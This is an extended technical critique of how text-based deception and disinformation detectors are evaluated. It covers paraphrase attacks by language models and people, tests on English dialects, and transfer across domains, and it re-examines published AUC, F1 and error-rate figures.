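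People who judged truthfulness directly did no better than chance on the original stories, and the rewriting misled them. Their AUC after rewriting was 0.43, which means that a rewritten lie seemed more truthful than an honest story about 57% of the time. For ratings of detail, the AUC fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, and the uncertainty in each figure is several times larger than that change. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that rewriting made these ratings ineffective, which they base on the difference between lies and truths no longer being significant.

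The study can't show that paraphrasing caused the fine-tuned model's 15-point loss of recall, because GPT-4-turbo rewrote only the lies. The rewriting also shortened the lies from an average of 275 words to 206, while the honest stories stayed at about 311. The gap in length between the classes grew from 0.37 to 1.34 standard deviations.

If story lengths follow a bell curve, a crude rule that calls every story under 293 words a lie would be right about 57% of the time on the original test set and about 77% of the time on the rewritten one, better than the fine-tuned model. The rewriting therefore made the lies easier to detect by length but harder for that model to detect. If the model had learned that short stories tend to be invented, the change in wording alone must have lowered its accuracy by more than 15 points. If it does not use length, the shortening may have removed sentences that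 had helped it detect the lies, and the change in wording would then have had a smaller effect.

The human ratings have the same weakness. GPT-4-turbo's polish might make honest stories more believable too, but the raters never saw a polished honest story.

### Why AUC rose when recall fell

In another version of the test, GPT-4-turbo added invented details to the lies, so the results aren't paraphrases. In one published example, it added a lake that "shimmered under the moonlight" to an account of a stay in a log cabin. The fine-tuned model caught slightly fewer of these lies than of the originals (recall fell from 0.80 to 0.77), but its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.85.

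The two measures can move apart because recall depends on the threshold and AUC only on the ranking. Suppose that four honest stories have deception scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5:

| | Scores of four lies | Lies caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 0.05, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 of 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| After rewriting | 0.45, 0.45, 0.8, 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 14/16 = 0.88 |

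Before rewriting, the lie that scores 0.05 ranks below every honest story. After rewriting, it ranks above three of them, which improves the AUC, but its score is still below the threshold. Another lie falls below the threshold but loses little rank.

Something similar probably happened in the study. The honest stories were the same texts in both tests, so the rise must have come almost entirely from the lies. The original AUC of 0.79 was also unusually low for an accuracy of 78%. If a detector's scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in each class, that accuracy goes with an AUC of about 0.86. The lower figure suggests that the model had been confidently wrong about some stories. Adding machine-written detail to every lie but no honest story could have moved the most convincing lies up the ranking. Some of the rise may also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap (0.73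 to 0.84 and 0.80 to 0.89).

Slightly more embellished lies got past the detector at the threshold in use, even though its AUC was higher. A vendor could still report the higher AUC as evidence that the detector copes well with such lies.

### Rewriting both lies and truths

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* by rewriting both classes and controlling length. They cut each story at the end of the sentence in which it passed 500 characters, and excluded rewrites that became much shorter. For their detector, they fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on Hippocorpus.

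Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, and 330 people tried to reverse the detector's verdict on stories by rewriting them without changing their meaning. They had up to ten attempts per story and received the detector's response after each one. After exclusions, 223 stories rewritten by people and 278 rewritten by Llama remained. As a control, Llama also paraphrased stories once under a neutral instruction that didn't mention deception.

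| Rewriter | Lies that passed as truthful | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, neutral paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

People succeeded about half the time, both at making lies look truthful and at making truths look deceptive. Llama made nine in ten lies pass as truthful, but made only five of 118 honest stories look deceptive. Pfründer and colleagues also tried Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, and both were, to some degree, worse at making truths look deceptive. On average, Llama lowered the detector's confidence in its original verdict by 60 points for lies and 10 for truths, Gemma 4 by 46 and 10, and Qwen 3 by 35 and 17.

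Llama made broadly the same changes to a story whether the story was supposed to sound honest or deceptive, and those changes made the detector more likely to call it truthful. The researchers think this is because Llama lacks a working idea of how lies read, which people have even if they can't describe it. They suspect that training language models to be honest and helpful is partly responsible.

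The neutral paraphrases suggest that generic polish accounts for much of the effect, even without any attempt to sound truthful. Over a third of the lies passed as truthful after Llama simply reworded them, while almost no truths were reclassified as lies. Asking for a truthful-sounding version raised the share of lies that passed by another 18 percentage points on the first attempt, and repeated attempts added 37 more.

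While ModernBERT tended to classify polished writing as honest, the fake news detectors that Su, Zhuo and colleagues tested tended to classify it as fake, because they had been trained on machine-written fakes. ModernBERT's training data, Hippocorpus, predates ChatGPT and has no such examples. The model learned from differences between human writers, and Llama's ordinary style seems to resemble that of the honest ones. Adding machine-written lies to the training data might reverse the bias.

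The results for the human rewrites are less secure because some people changed more than the wording. The researchers had 349 raters score, from 1 to 5, how realistically each story followed from a summary of the original event. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and the human versions 3.15. The researchers then dropped the 70 lowest-rated human versions, but raters can't catch every altered claim from a three-sentence summary. In one published example, an account of a particular day out with a niece became an account of how such days usually go. Some of the human rewrites may therefore have succeeded because they changed the content.

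### What the 91% measures

The researchers rewrote only stories that ModernBERT had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its accuracy on the originals was 100%. Its AUC was 1 because it ranked every honest story in this set above every lie.

Pfründer and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 before rewriting, but that figure covers the full test set, including stories the detector misclassified. The rewritten stories were all ones it had classified correctly, so their AUC before rewriting was 1.00. After rewriting, the AUC was 0.77 for Llama's versions and 0.59 for the human ones. Llama's rewriting therefore lowered the AUC by 23 points, rather than the 9 suggested by a comparison with 0.86, and human rewriting lowered it by 41.

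The detector caught only 9% of Llama's rewritten lies, yet its AUC was 0.77. It classified most of the lies as truthful, but still tended to rate them as more suspicious than the rewritten truths. A stricter threshold would catch some of these lies again, but would also wrongly flag more people who told the truth.

Testing only stories that the detector first classified correctly makes it look more fragile than it is. Limiting the test to confident verdicts has the opposite effect, because it excludes stories near the threshold, which would have been easier to flip.

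The way successes were counted is more one-sided, because a rewriter needed only one success in ten attempts. Llama was also the most effective of the three language models tried. The 91% therefore applies to a determined liar who can keep consulting the detector. The 35% is more relevant to someone who runs a false statement through a chatbot once, without thinking about detectors.

### Honest people who edit with software

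Many honest people use software to tidy their writing, including some who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. An insurer or a court would want to know whether this puts them at risk of being wrongly flagged as lying. Kleinberg's study doesn't show whether it does, because nobody rewrote the honest stories.

Llama's neutral paraphrases are direct evidence of how rewording affects the detector, and the results are mostly reassuring. After paraphrasing, the detector's verdict changed from truthful to deceptive for 0.8% of the true stories, or one out of roughly 125. Its confidence that a true story was truthful fell by only about 1 point on average. With so few stories, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 4%.

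However, the test left out the honest writers most at risk of being judged deceptive. Only about 118 of the 243 honest stories in the full test set met the confidence requirement. ModernBERT flagged 27% of the honest stories in their original form, and the study doesn't show whether paraphrasing would have cleared those writers or made their position worse. It might well have helped some of them, since it helped many lies pass as honest.

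There is also no control in which people rewrote statements without trying to change the detector's verdict. People made 52% of truthful statements look deceptive, but they were trying to. That figure is weak evidence of what happens when a police officer writes up a witness's account, or a solicitor redrafts it, with no such aim.

Honest people who don't use such software may face the greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Suppose a detector receives equal numbers of lies and truths like those in the control, all paraphrased. It would pass 99.2% of the truths and 35.4% of the lies, so about 26% of the statements it passed would be lies. An organisation that noticed this might lower the score at which it flags a statement. That would catch more paraphrased lies, but it would also flag more honest people, probably starting with those who wrote their statements unaided.

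These results come from one detector tested on short diary-like stories. On transcripts from real trials, ModernBERT was right only 59% of the time, so its tolerance of edited stories is weak evidence that it would tolerate edited testimony. An auditor should take honest statements from the intended setting, including some that the detector already flags, and run them through the editing software that people there use. Comparing the false positive rates before and after editing would show whether the software helps or harms those writers.

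## Testing on English dialects

Most people would find it harder to stop using the grammar they grew up with than to stop using editing software. In the largest test of how dialect affects detectors, Lucas and colleagues ran 16 disinformation detectors on versions of the same texts in 50 English dialects. As in the other tests on news, the labels don't record whether anyone lied.

Most of the fine-tuned detectors lost a point or two, but two of them collapsed on one kind of test. Small zero-shot models lost up to 27 points. The published tables are fairly good evidence for the small losses but much weaker evidence for the paper's explanation of the collapses. They also conflict over whether dialect mainly causes detectors to miss disinformation or to raise false alarms.

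### Fifty versions of 4,200 texts

Lucas and colleagues took human-written and machine-written texts from nine existing datasets of political news, health claims, social media rumours and disinformation written by language models. They ran the texts through Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program described earlier, and filtered the output. The 194,960 samples they kept are versions of only about 4,200 originals, so a tester can learn a lot from the corpus about dialect rules but much less about the range of topics and writers.

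Seven of the detectors are fine-tuned relatives of BERT, three are older neural networks, and six are zero-shot language models. The study asks four questions:

- How well does a detector trained only on SAE handle dialects it has never seen?
- Does it help to train on dialect text?
- Does a detector trained on one dialect work on the other 49? (This gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs.)
- Do fine-tuned detectors cope better than zero-shot models?

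### The average loss and the worst dialect

The table gives F1, in percent, for seven of the ten detectors trained only on SAE. CT-BERT is a BERT model with extra training on tweets about COVID-19. TextCNN, BiGRU and dEFEND are the older networks.

| Detector | Human text, SAE | Human text, dialect average | Human text, worst dialect | AI text, SAE | AI text, dialect average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
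| BERT-Large | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 97.8 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| mDeBERTa | 98.2 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| TextCNN | 96.9 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| BiGRU | 98.1 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| dEFEND | 97.5 | 93.9 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 98.3 |
| CT-BERT | 85.9 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 99.4 |

On human-written text, every detector except CT-BERT lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points. These losses are small in absolute terms, but BERT-Large's shortfall from a perfect score grew by about 80%, from 1.9 points to 3.4.

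Detectors with similar averages can differ greatly on individual dialects. BERT-Large and BiGRU are half a point apart on average, but more than 12 points apart on the everyday form of Fiji English, the worst dialect for both. By BERTScore, the versions in this dialect differed most from the originals. On rural AAE, BiGRU lost 9.4 points and dEFEND 13.1, while BERT-Large lost 1.9. On Chicano English, where Multi-VALUE changes little, BiGRU and dEFEND did slightly better than on SAE.

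CT-BERT scored more than 11 points higher on the dialect versions than on SAE, probably because of a fault in its SAE result. Lucas and colleagues suggest that training on COVID-19 tweets left it poorly suited to news articles. But the dialect texts are versions of the same articles, so that mismatch should have lowered both scores.

No detector did worse on AI-generated text when the dialect changed. Lucas and colleagues think that machine writing contains statistical traces that survive the change, but these traces can't explain the result on their own. The paper gives separate error rates for real and fake texts in this test, which implies that both classes were machine-written. To score 99%, a detector must therefore pick up some difference between machine-written fake news and machine-written real news, perhaps one created by how the researchers who made the datasets prompted the language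 models.

The scores for single dialects on AI text also look odd. On each of the ten detectors, Nigerian, Ghanaian, Cameroon, Kenyan, Ugandan and Tanzanian English have identical scores to one decimal place. The same six also have identical scores in the test that mixes human and AI text, but their scores on human text differ. Separate measurements would rarely agree so exactly, so an auditor should ask for the raw predictions before relying on any single-dialect figure for AI or mixed text.

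### Scores that look too high

An F1 of 98 is suspiciously high, because fact-checkers need outside evidence to judge many of these claims and the detector is given only their wording. BiGRU, a much older design, also matched BERT-Large on SAE, which suggests that simple patterns are enough to predict the labels.

As with the hotel reviews, a text's source may reveal its label if one dataset supplies mostly fakes and another mostly real news. In the error analysis, two datasets account for about 90% of the missed fakes, and Twitter posts account for 72% of the false alarms but only a third of the test data. These uneven errors don't prove that the detectors recognise sources, but the source-prediction check described earlier would show how easily they could.

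Such artifacts make the small drops in performance across dialects hard to interpret, because Multi-VALUE changes grammar but leaves most names and topics in place. A detector that recognises COVID-19 claims from one collection would keep working in 50 dialects without being robust in any useful sense.

Lucas and colleagues describe their scores as macro F1, but the numbers fit the F1 of a single class. One zero-shot model labelled every text fake and scored 66.7, which is the F1 for the fake class when half of the texts are fake. Its macro F1 would have been 33.3. Single-class F1 can stay high while a detector fails on the other class. After training on SAE and dialect text together, dEFEND had an F1 of 87.5 although it mislabelled about 45% of one class.

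### Words lost in the rewriting

Some of the loss may come from damaged text. These are extracts from examples that Lucas and colleagues publish:

| Original | Version | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| I voted with Trump on trade. | She voted Trump trade. | Channel Islands |
| Words I have NEVER said to anyone. | Words NEVER said anyone. | North of England |
| more difficult to enforce than limits placed on travelers | like more difficult to enforce limits placed travelers | Newfoundland |
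| among the top reasons | the top reasons | Newfoundland |

"She voted" is a claim about a different person, so the original label may no longer apply. Without "than", the sentence no longer compares travel restrictions. Examples in three dialects from different places are missing the same sort of small word, and two of the Newfoundland examples have "covid-" instead of "covid-19". These errors are more likely to come from a fault in processing the text than from dialect grammar.

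The paper's own check points the same way. A language model listed every change in each version and looked it up in eWAVE, the atlas of English dialects:

feature accuracy = changes that are features of the target dialect / all changes

The average score was 0.20 for human-written text and 0.10 for AI text. Nigerian English had the highest score on human-written text, 0.46, and White South African English the lowest, 0.03. Multi-VALUE takes its rules from eWAVE, so the score should be near 1 if the program is correct and the judge is competent. Either something else altered the texts, as the missing words suggest, or the language model was a poor judge. Lucas and colleagues did not filter the samples by this score, and the check found no valid feature in 32% of the human-written versions they kept.

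Researchers have identified several dialect features that seem to trigger errors, including the plural marker in "expert them" and the "a-" in "a-raising false hope them". These features may well matter, but the published examples are often missing small words as well. To separate the two causes, a tester could delete the same words from the Standard American English originals and run the detector on those. If verdicts change about as often as they do for the dialect versions, the missing words explain the changes, rather than the dialect.

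### Collapse or failed training?

The two collapses happened when detectors trained on a mixture of human and AI text in SAE were tested on the same mixture in dialect. Lucas and colleagues report RoBERTa-Large's score on unseen dialects as 87.3 in the summary of their training comparison, but in the full results 87.3 is its score on SAE and its dialect average is 67.3. The lower dialect figure is probably right, because the paper also reports a loss of 20 points. XLM-RoBERTa, a related model trained on many languages, has a dialect score of 83.3 in the summary and 30.2 in the full results.

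The table uses the full results for training on SAE alone. All the tests are on dialect text.

| Detector | Trained on SAE | Trained on dialects | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 67.3 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 30.2 | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| BERT-Large | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| mDeBERTa | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| BiGRU | 96.1 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| dEFEND | 94.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |

Without any dialect training, RoBERTa-Large scored 96.3 on human-written dialect text and 99.5 on AI dialect text, and XLM-RoBERTa scored 94.9 and 98.0. Both could evidently handle the dialects, so RoBERTa-Large's recovery to 97.1 is not strong evidence that dialect training helps. On the mixture, XLM-RoBERTa scored only 63.3 even on SAE, so something other than dialect had gone wrong.

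Failed training is the simplest explanation. Fine-tuning a large model occasionally fails outright, and the same recipe then works with a different random starting point. The error analysis also suggests failed training. Lucas and colleagues say they left XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa out of its counts because both gave every text the same label. But in the main results both score about 95 on human-written dialect text, which a detector that gives every text the same label could not do, so the two analyses must have used different runs or different predictions. Training each detector five times and reporting the spread would show whether the collapse happens again. The published standard deviations can't show this because they measure variation across dialects.

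Dialect training either barely changed the other detectors' scores or lowered them. BERT-Large's score changed by 0.3 points, while BiGRU and dEFEND lost about five or six. The advice to train on dialects without SAE has even weaker support. Leaving SAE out raised scores on dialect text by 1.1 points for BERT-Large and 0.2 for RoBERTa-Large. A detector trained this way might also work poorly for a site's users who write in SAE.

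Lucas and colleagues also conclude, in the published abstract, that multilingual models generalise well while "monolingual models like RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa" fail. But XLM-RoBERTa is multilingual, and they mark it as such in their own list of models. Grouping it correctly removes most of the pattern. On human-written dialect text, the three multilingual models averaged 96.1, and BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa averaged 95.9. On the mixture, BERT-Large did slightly better than mDeBERTa, the best of the multilingual models.

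The tests of transfer between dialects can't support the claim, because they included no monolingual transformer to compare with the multilingual ones. Of the five detectors tested, mDeBERTa had the highest average score, 97.2, and XLM-RoBERTa had the lowest, 39.8. Both are multilingual, and the other three are the older networks. mDeBERTa's consistency is also less certain than it appears in the summary, where its scores range from 95.9 to 97.9. Across the full set of dialect pairs, they range from 79.4 to 99.5.

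The paper ranks dialects as sources of training data by averaging the scores of these five detectors, with Ghanaian English at the top and Scottish English at the bottom. XLM-RoBERTa's scores ranged from 30.0 to 80.3, and a 50-point difference in one detector's score changes the average by 10 points. mDeBERTa alone did about as well after training on Scottish English as after training on most other dialects. The ranking may therefore depend heavily on which of XLM-RoBERTa's training runs failed, and it is a poor basis for choosing training data.

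### Missed disinformation or false alarms?

A detector's errors on dialect text can harm the community that uses the dialect. If the detector misses fake news written in the dialect, the community's members see more fake news. If it flags their honest dialect posts, a site that uses the detector may hide or remove them.

Lucas and colleagues report evidence for both harms from a single test of SAE-trained detectors on human-written dialect text. Averaged over ten detectors, the FNR rose by 1.4 points and the FPR by 0.6. The FNR rose more than the FPR in 33 of the 50 dialects. But the error analysis, which counts texts that a detector classified correctly in SAE and incorrectly in dialect, found 27,020 false positives and only 4,169 false negatives.

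Counts and rates can support different conclusions without either being wrong. If honest texts greatly outnumber fakes, a small rise in the FPR produces many false alarms. The counts also leave out verdicts that improved, and they cover eight detectors instead of ten. CT-BERT's apparent improvement, which comes from its odd SAE result, lowers the average rise in the FNR. Without that result, the average rise is about 3.7 points and the FNR rises more than the FPR in all 50 dialects, which increases the conflict with the counts.

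None of this can explain the figures for dEFEND. In the table of rates, it flagged at most 1.9% of the honest texts in any dialect, but the error analysis lists 6,094 new false positives, or about 122 per dialect. At a rate of 1.9%, 122 false positives would require more than 6,400 honest texts in each dialect, and the corpus has at most 4,247 texts per dialect, including fakes.

A swap of the two labels would explain the conflict. The rates below are averages over the 50 dialects, calculated from the published table.

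| Detector | FPR | FNR | Counted false positives | Counted false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 1.2% | 10.5% | 6,094 | 219 |
| BiGRU | 1.9% | 6.1% | 3,538 | 459 |
| BERT-Large | 3.8% | 4.6% | 2,751 | 830 |
| TextCNN | 6.5% | 4.9% | 2,814 | 1,036 |

The counts of false positives rise with the false negative rate, and the counts of false negatives rise with the false positive rate. Of the eight detectors, the six with the most counted false positives also have the six highest false negative rates, in the same order. The dialects show the same pattern. Fiji English, rural African American English and Bahamian English have the most false positives in the error analysis and some of the highest false negative rates in the other table.

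The published examples suggest that the error analysis has the labels the right way round. Its missed fakes include the claim that a flu shot raises the risk of coronavirus by 36%, and its false alarms include a sober report about vaccine supply chains. If the labels are right, the table of rates is reversed and the main harm is to honest writers. But a dozen examples could have been sorted by hand, so they can't settle the question. Checking the original predictions could settle it in minutes. Until someone does, the study isn't good evidence that one harm outweighs the other.

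The other breakdowns by type of error are weaker evidence, because many of the rates are estimated from F1. A single F1 score fits many combinations of FPR and FNR, so the estimates depend on an assumption about how errors divide between the two. For AI text, the FPR is about a fifth of the two rates combined on SAE and about three-fifths on dialect, for every detector. That change in the assumed split produces the finding that detectors over-flag AI text in all 50 dialects. For mixed text, the estimates hold the FPR constant, so any loss in performance has to appear as missed disinformation.

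### Confident errors

In the error analysis, 81.4% of the false positives and 75.5% of the false negatives had confidence above 0.95, so a moderator who saw only the uncertain verdicts would miss most of the errors. A site with a cut-off at 0.95 would send about 5,000 of the 27,020 false positives to a moderator and act on the other 22,000.

The detectors with the best F1 scores are the most overconfident when they are wrong. RoBERTa-Large had an average confidence of 0.995 on its false positives, and 96% of them were above the confidence cut-off, compared with 60% for TextCNN. Swapping the labels would not change the conclusion, because the detectors make most errors of both kinds with high confidence.

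Lucas and colleagues also rule out any repair that adjusts confidence scores or thresholds. Their figures don't establish that, because they give the detector's confidence only for its errors. If its correct verdicts average 0.9999 and its errors 0.995, a cut-off at 0.999 could still separate many of the errors from the correct verdicts. A tester needs confidence scores for both correct and incorrect verdicts on dialect text to know whether any cut-off works.

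### Zero-shot models and refusals

The zero-shot models did much worse than the fine-tuned ones on dialect text. The table shows their F1 scores and the share of dialect texts for which they gave no usable answer.

| Model | SAE | Dialect average | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89.3 | 78.3 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 67.2 | 5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 75.7 | 48.4 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 64% |
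| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 33.7 | 22.1 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.1 | 0.2 | 98% |

According to the paper, F1 leaves out refusals and other unusable answers, but its numbers show that they count as missed fakes. Qwen3-8B had a precision of 73.8% and caught 12.4% of all fakes, which gives an F1 of about 21. If unusable answers were equally common for fake and real texts, the model caught about 34% of the fakes it answered on, and its F1 on all the texts it answered on would be about 47. That is still poor, but much of the reported failure comes from the model not answering in one word.

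Dialect isn't the main cause of that failure either, because Llama-3.2-1B scored only 2.1 on SAE and so could hardly follow the instruction in any variety. Its loss of 1.9 points is small only because it couldn't have lost more than 2.1.

Gemma-3-1B had the largest loss, 27 points, which refusals can't explain because it answered 92% of the time. It is a very small model, and none of the six has more than 8 billion parameters. The results are a good reason to test such models before using them for moderation, but they don't show how well a large current model would do.

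Mistral-7B's 11-point loss comes entirely from 14 of the 50 dialects, where it averaged 47.4. In the other 36 it averaged 90.4, slightly above its score on SAE. Distance from SAE doesn't explain this split, since the 14 include colloquial American English and East Anglian English, which are close to the standard, while the 36 include rural AAE and Singapore English. The same 14 were the worst for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but the fine-tuned detectors don't show a similar split. A fault in preparing or running those 14 sets would explain the split better.

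The claims about the errors of zero-shot models need the same caution. One table reports that Mistral-7B misses 98.8% of fakes in SAE, which would put its F1 below 3, but its reported F1 is 89.3. The finding that zero-shot models over-flag every dialect results from how the table measures false positives. It counts only texts whose label differs from the one the model gave the SAE version, so the SAE figure is zero by definition and the dialect figure can't be lower.

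Lucas and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by trying four prompts and several sets of labelled examples on three small models and five dialects. With two SAE examples, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on dialect text rose from 18.1 to 62.3. With the same two examples in the dialect being tested, it reached only 23.8. They infer that the model can't understand dialect even in its examples. But every single-dialect score in this experiment could have come from a test on five fake and five real texts. If the tests were that small, one changed verdict could move a score by more than 10 points, and the surprising finding that SAE examples help more than dialect ones needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

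### What natural dialect writing adds

The lost words and altered claims also weaken Lucas and colleagues' view that the losses they measured are a lower bound, because this damage probably made those losses larger. The versions with no valid dialect feature may have made them smaller. Nobody can tell which effect is larger because, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge, no dataset contains disinformation that people wrote in these dialects.

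Research on hate speech shows that real writing contains spellings that a grammar program never produces. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) examines African American English on Twitter and points out that dialects also differ from the standard in their sounds. Many dialects were mainly spoken until social media brought them into writing. When people spell words as they say them, the resulting strings may not appear in a detector's training data.

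*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate how likely a tweet is to be in African American English (AAE). Toxic language detectors associate markers of AAE with toxicity, so sites suppress posts by Black authors more often than posts by others. A false alarm on natural text affects a real author, so this evidence is closer to the harm that a site needs to prevent. However, each tweet's dialect is only estimated, and the tweets are not matched pairs, so they may differ in topic as well as grammar. Toxicity is also a different label from deception, and the size of the bias may not carry over to deception detectors.

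Asking a language model whether dialect affects it cannot replace either kind of test, because the model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, while the flip rate measures the effect directly. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), three models that judged toxicity reported an influence of dialect in 23% of cases on average for standard English, 48% for Irish English and 62% for the English of isolated communities in the American Southeast. The paper nevertheless describes their judgments as consistent.

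Auditors can test for false alarms without a corpus of dialect disinformation by using existing honest posts in AAE, Indian English or Nigerian English. Speakers can confirm the dialect, and fact-checkers can confirm the claims. If a detector flags 4% of 1,000 honest texts in a dialect and 2% of 1,000 honest SAE texts on similar topics, the gap is 2 percentage points, give or take about 1.5. Missed disinformation is harder to measure, and for now testers have to rely on rewritten fakes that speakers of the dialect have corrected. Lucas and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for each family of dialects before deployment and testing again after every retraining, advice that holds however the conflicts in their tables are resolved.

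## Testing on new topics, registers and communities of writers

Rewriting a text in another dialect keeps its topic and claims, but a detector in use will also receive texts on new subjects, in new formats and from people unlike those who wrote its training data. Testers study this with a transfer test, training a detector on one collection of texts and testing it on another. Most transfer tests change several things at once, so a low score seldom shows which change caused the failure.

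### How to read a transfer grid

A tester with several collections of texts can train one detector on each collection and test it on all of them. The results form a grid with a row for each training collection and a column for each test collection. The diagonal cells show how well each detector does on new texts from its own collection, and the other cells show how well it transfers to the other collections.

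It is tempting to read along a row and compare a detector's score at home with its score elsewhere. But some collections are harder than others for any detector. Reading down a column avoids this problem, because every detector in the column classifies the same texts:

transfer loss = score of a detector trained on the target collection − score of a detector trained elsewhere

Even a fair measure of the loss doesn't explain it. The table shows what changes in four possible transfer tests.

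| Trained on | Tested on | Topic | Register | Writers | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Court testimony | New | New | New | New |
| News outlets' tweets | Reddit comments on the outlets' stories | Similar | New | New | Same list of outlets |
| Book reviews | Electronics reviews | New | Same | Perhaps shared | Same |
| American essays on abortion | Indian essays on abortion | Same | Same | New | Same |

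In the first test, accuracy could fall because testimony and hotel reviews cover different topics, because speech differs from writing, or because the reviews are labeled by their source and the testimony by a court's findings. The third and fourth tests come closer to isolating the effects of topic and community.

### From tweets to Reddit comments

Glenski, Ayton and colleagues carried out the second test in the table in 2020, a year before their work on altered tweets, and reported it in *Towards Trustworthy Deception Detection*. As in the later study, they labelled texts by news outlet. Their Twitter data were retweets of the outlets' posts, and their Reddit data were comments on posts that linked to the same outlets. They trained three detectors, one on each platform and one on both, using the same type of neural network, a shared vocabulary and at most 100 words of each text.

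| Trained on | Twitter: recall | Twitter: FPR | Reddit: recall | Reddit: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 81% | 54% | 10% | 11% |
| Reddit | 11% | 13% | 49% | 38% |
| Both | 80% | 40% | 72% | 41% |

Glenski and colleagues observe that both single-platform detectors label too many texts trustworthy on the other platform. The Twitter detector also flagged 10% of the deceptive Reddit comments and 11% of the trustworthy ones, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. Its false positive rate fell from 54% on Twitter to 11% on Reddit, and a vendor who reported only that rate could present the move as an improvement.

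Averaged over the two classes, the Twitter detector's accuracy fell 14 points, from 63.5% on Twitter to 49.5% on Reddit. But the Reddit detector reached only 55.5% on Reddit, so the transfer loss was 6 points. The other 8 points of the drop came from the Reddit comments being hard to classify, even for a detector trained on them.

Reddit comments may be hard to classify because of how they got their labels. Glenski and colleagues regard the classes as defined in the same way on both platforms, since the list of outlets is the same. But moving from Twitter to Reddit changes the meaning of the label as well as the register. A Twitter label describes the outlet that wrote the text, while a Reddit label describes the outlet a user is commenting on, so a user who debunks a hoax counts as deceptive.

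The detector trained on both platforms did best overall, averaging 70% on Twitter and 65.5% on Reddit. It also had about twice as much training data as either of the others, which may partly explain the gain.

The same paper includes a test on 7,316 tweets in English, French, German, Russian and Spanish. It compares a detector trained on all five languages with detectors that were each trained and tested on the same single language. It therefore gives no evidence about transfer to an unseen language. All the tweets were clickbait, conspiracy or propaganda, so the test could not measure false alarms on honest texts.

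### Grids of many collections

In 2023, Velutharambath and Klinger fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each of the 14 collections in UNIDECOR and tested each detector on all 14. For most collections, the detector trained on that collection did better than detectors trained on the others. Transfer worked best between collections with similar vocabulary, such as two sets of opinion essays or two sets of reviews.

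Even the favourable results need a baseline. The scores are F1 for the deceptive class, and a program that calls every text deceptive gets

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where *p* is the share of deceptive texts. One of the better transfers runs between the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues and the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, a set of hotel and appliance reviews by crowd workers. A detector trained on the Boulder reviews scored 0.66 on the hotel reviews. Half of those are deceptive, so a program that always answered "deceptive" would have scored 0.67.

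In the other direction the score was 0.76, but the paper is inconsistent about the Boulder reviews. Its text describes 451 of the 1,492 as truthful, while its table lists 451 as deceptive. The text seems more likely to be right, because the collection has two kinds of deceptive review and only one kind of truthful review. In that case the baseline is 0.82, and the detector did worse than a program that ignores the text of the reviews. If the table is right, the baseline is 0.46 and the detector transferred successfully.

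Accuracy can mislead in the opposite way, by making a detector that catches no lies look good. Accuracy was 0.95 on messages from the game *Diplomacy* and 0.77 on posts from online games of Mafia, but F1 was 0 on both. These accuracies match the shares of truthful texts, as expected if the detectors called every text truthful.

UNIDECOR also shows that a cue can reverse between collections of the same kind of text. The word "I" was associated with deception in the hotel reviews (a correlation of −0.33) and with honesty in Amazon book reviews (0.39). A detector that had learned the hotel pattern would wrongly count "I" as a sign of deception in the book reviews. In *Diplomacy* and Mafia messages, the word had almost no correlation with deception or honesty.

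RoBERTa dates from 2019, and Velutharambath and Klinger used its default settings without tuning it to any collection, so these scores don't show the best a current model could do. But *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains* reports a similar pattern, with a large gap between performance within and across five domains.

### Pooled scores that look like transfer

Some papers call a detector "cross-domain" or "domain-independent" because it was trained and tested on several domains together. Its test score doesn't measure transfer to a new domain, since the training data included every domain in the test.

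DIFrauD, the seven-domain benchmark of Boumber and colleagues, can be used to test detectors on new kinds of text. They report that their adapter, a small add-on to a language model, beats its competitors on the benchmark. Other developers have since used DIFrauD, including Daxlia, whose model card for *Verite!* describes a ModernBERT detector as cross-domain. The card gives the detector's macro F1 as 0.85, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression on weighted word counts. The detector was trained on all seven domains, so this pooled score gives little indication of how well it would work on an eighth.

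Pooling can reward a detector for recognising the domain, because the share of deceptive texts can differ between domains. This shortcut may also explain the high scores in the dialect tests. The sources in *Deception Detection with Feature-Augmentation by soft Domain Transfer* (2023) include a training set of 5,092 legitimate and 629 phishing emails, and a collection of 4,023 non-rumour and 2,402 rumour tweets. Labelling every email "honest" would be right 89% of the time, and doing the same for the tweets would be right 63% of the time.

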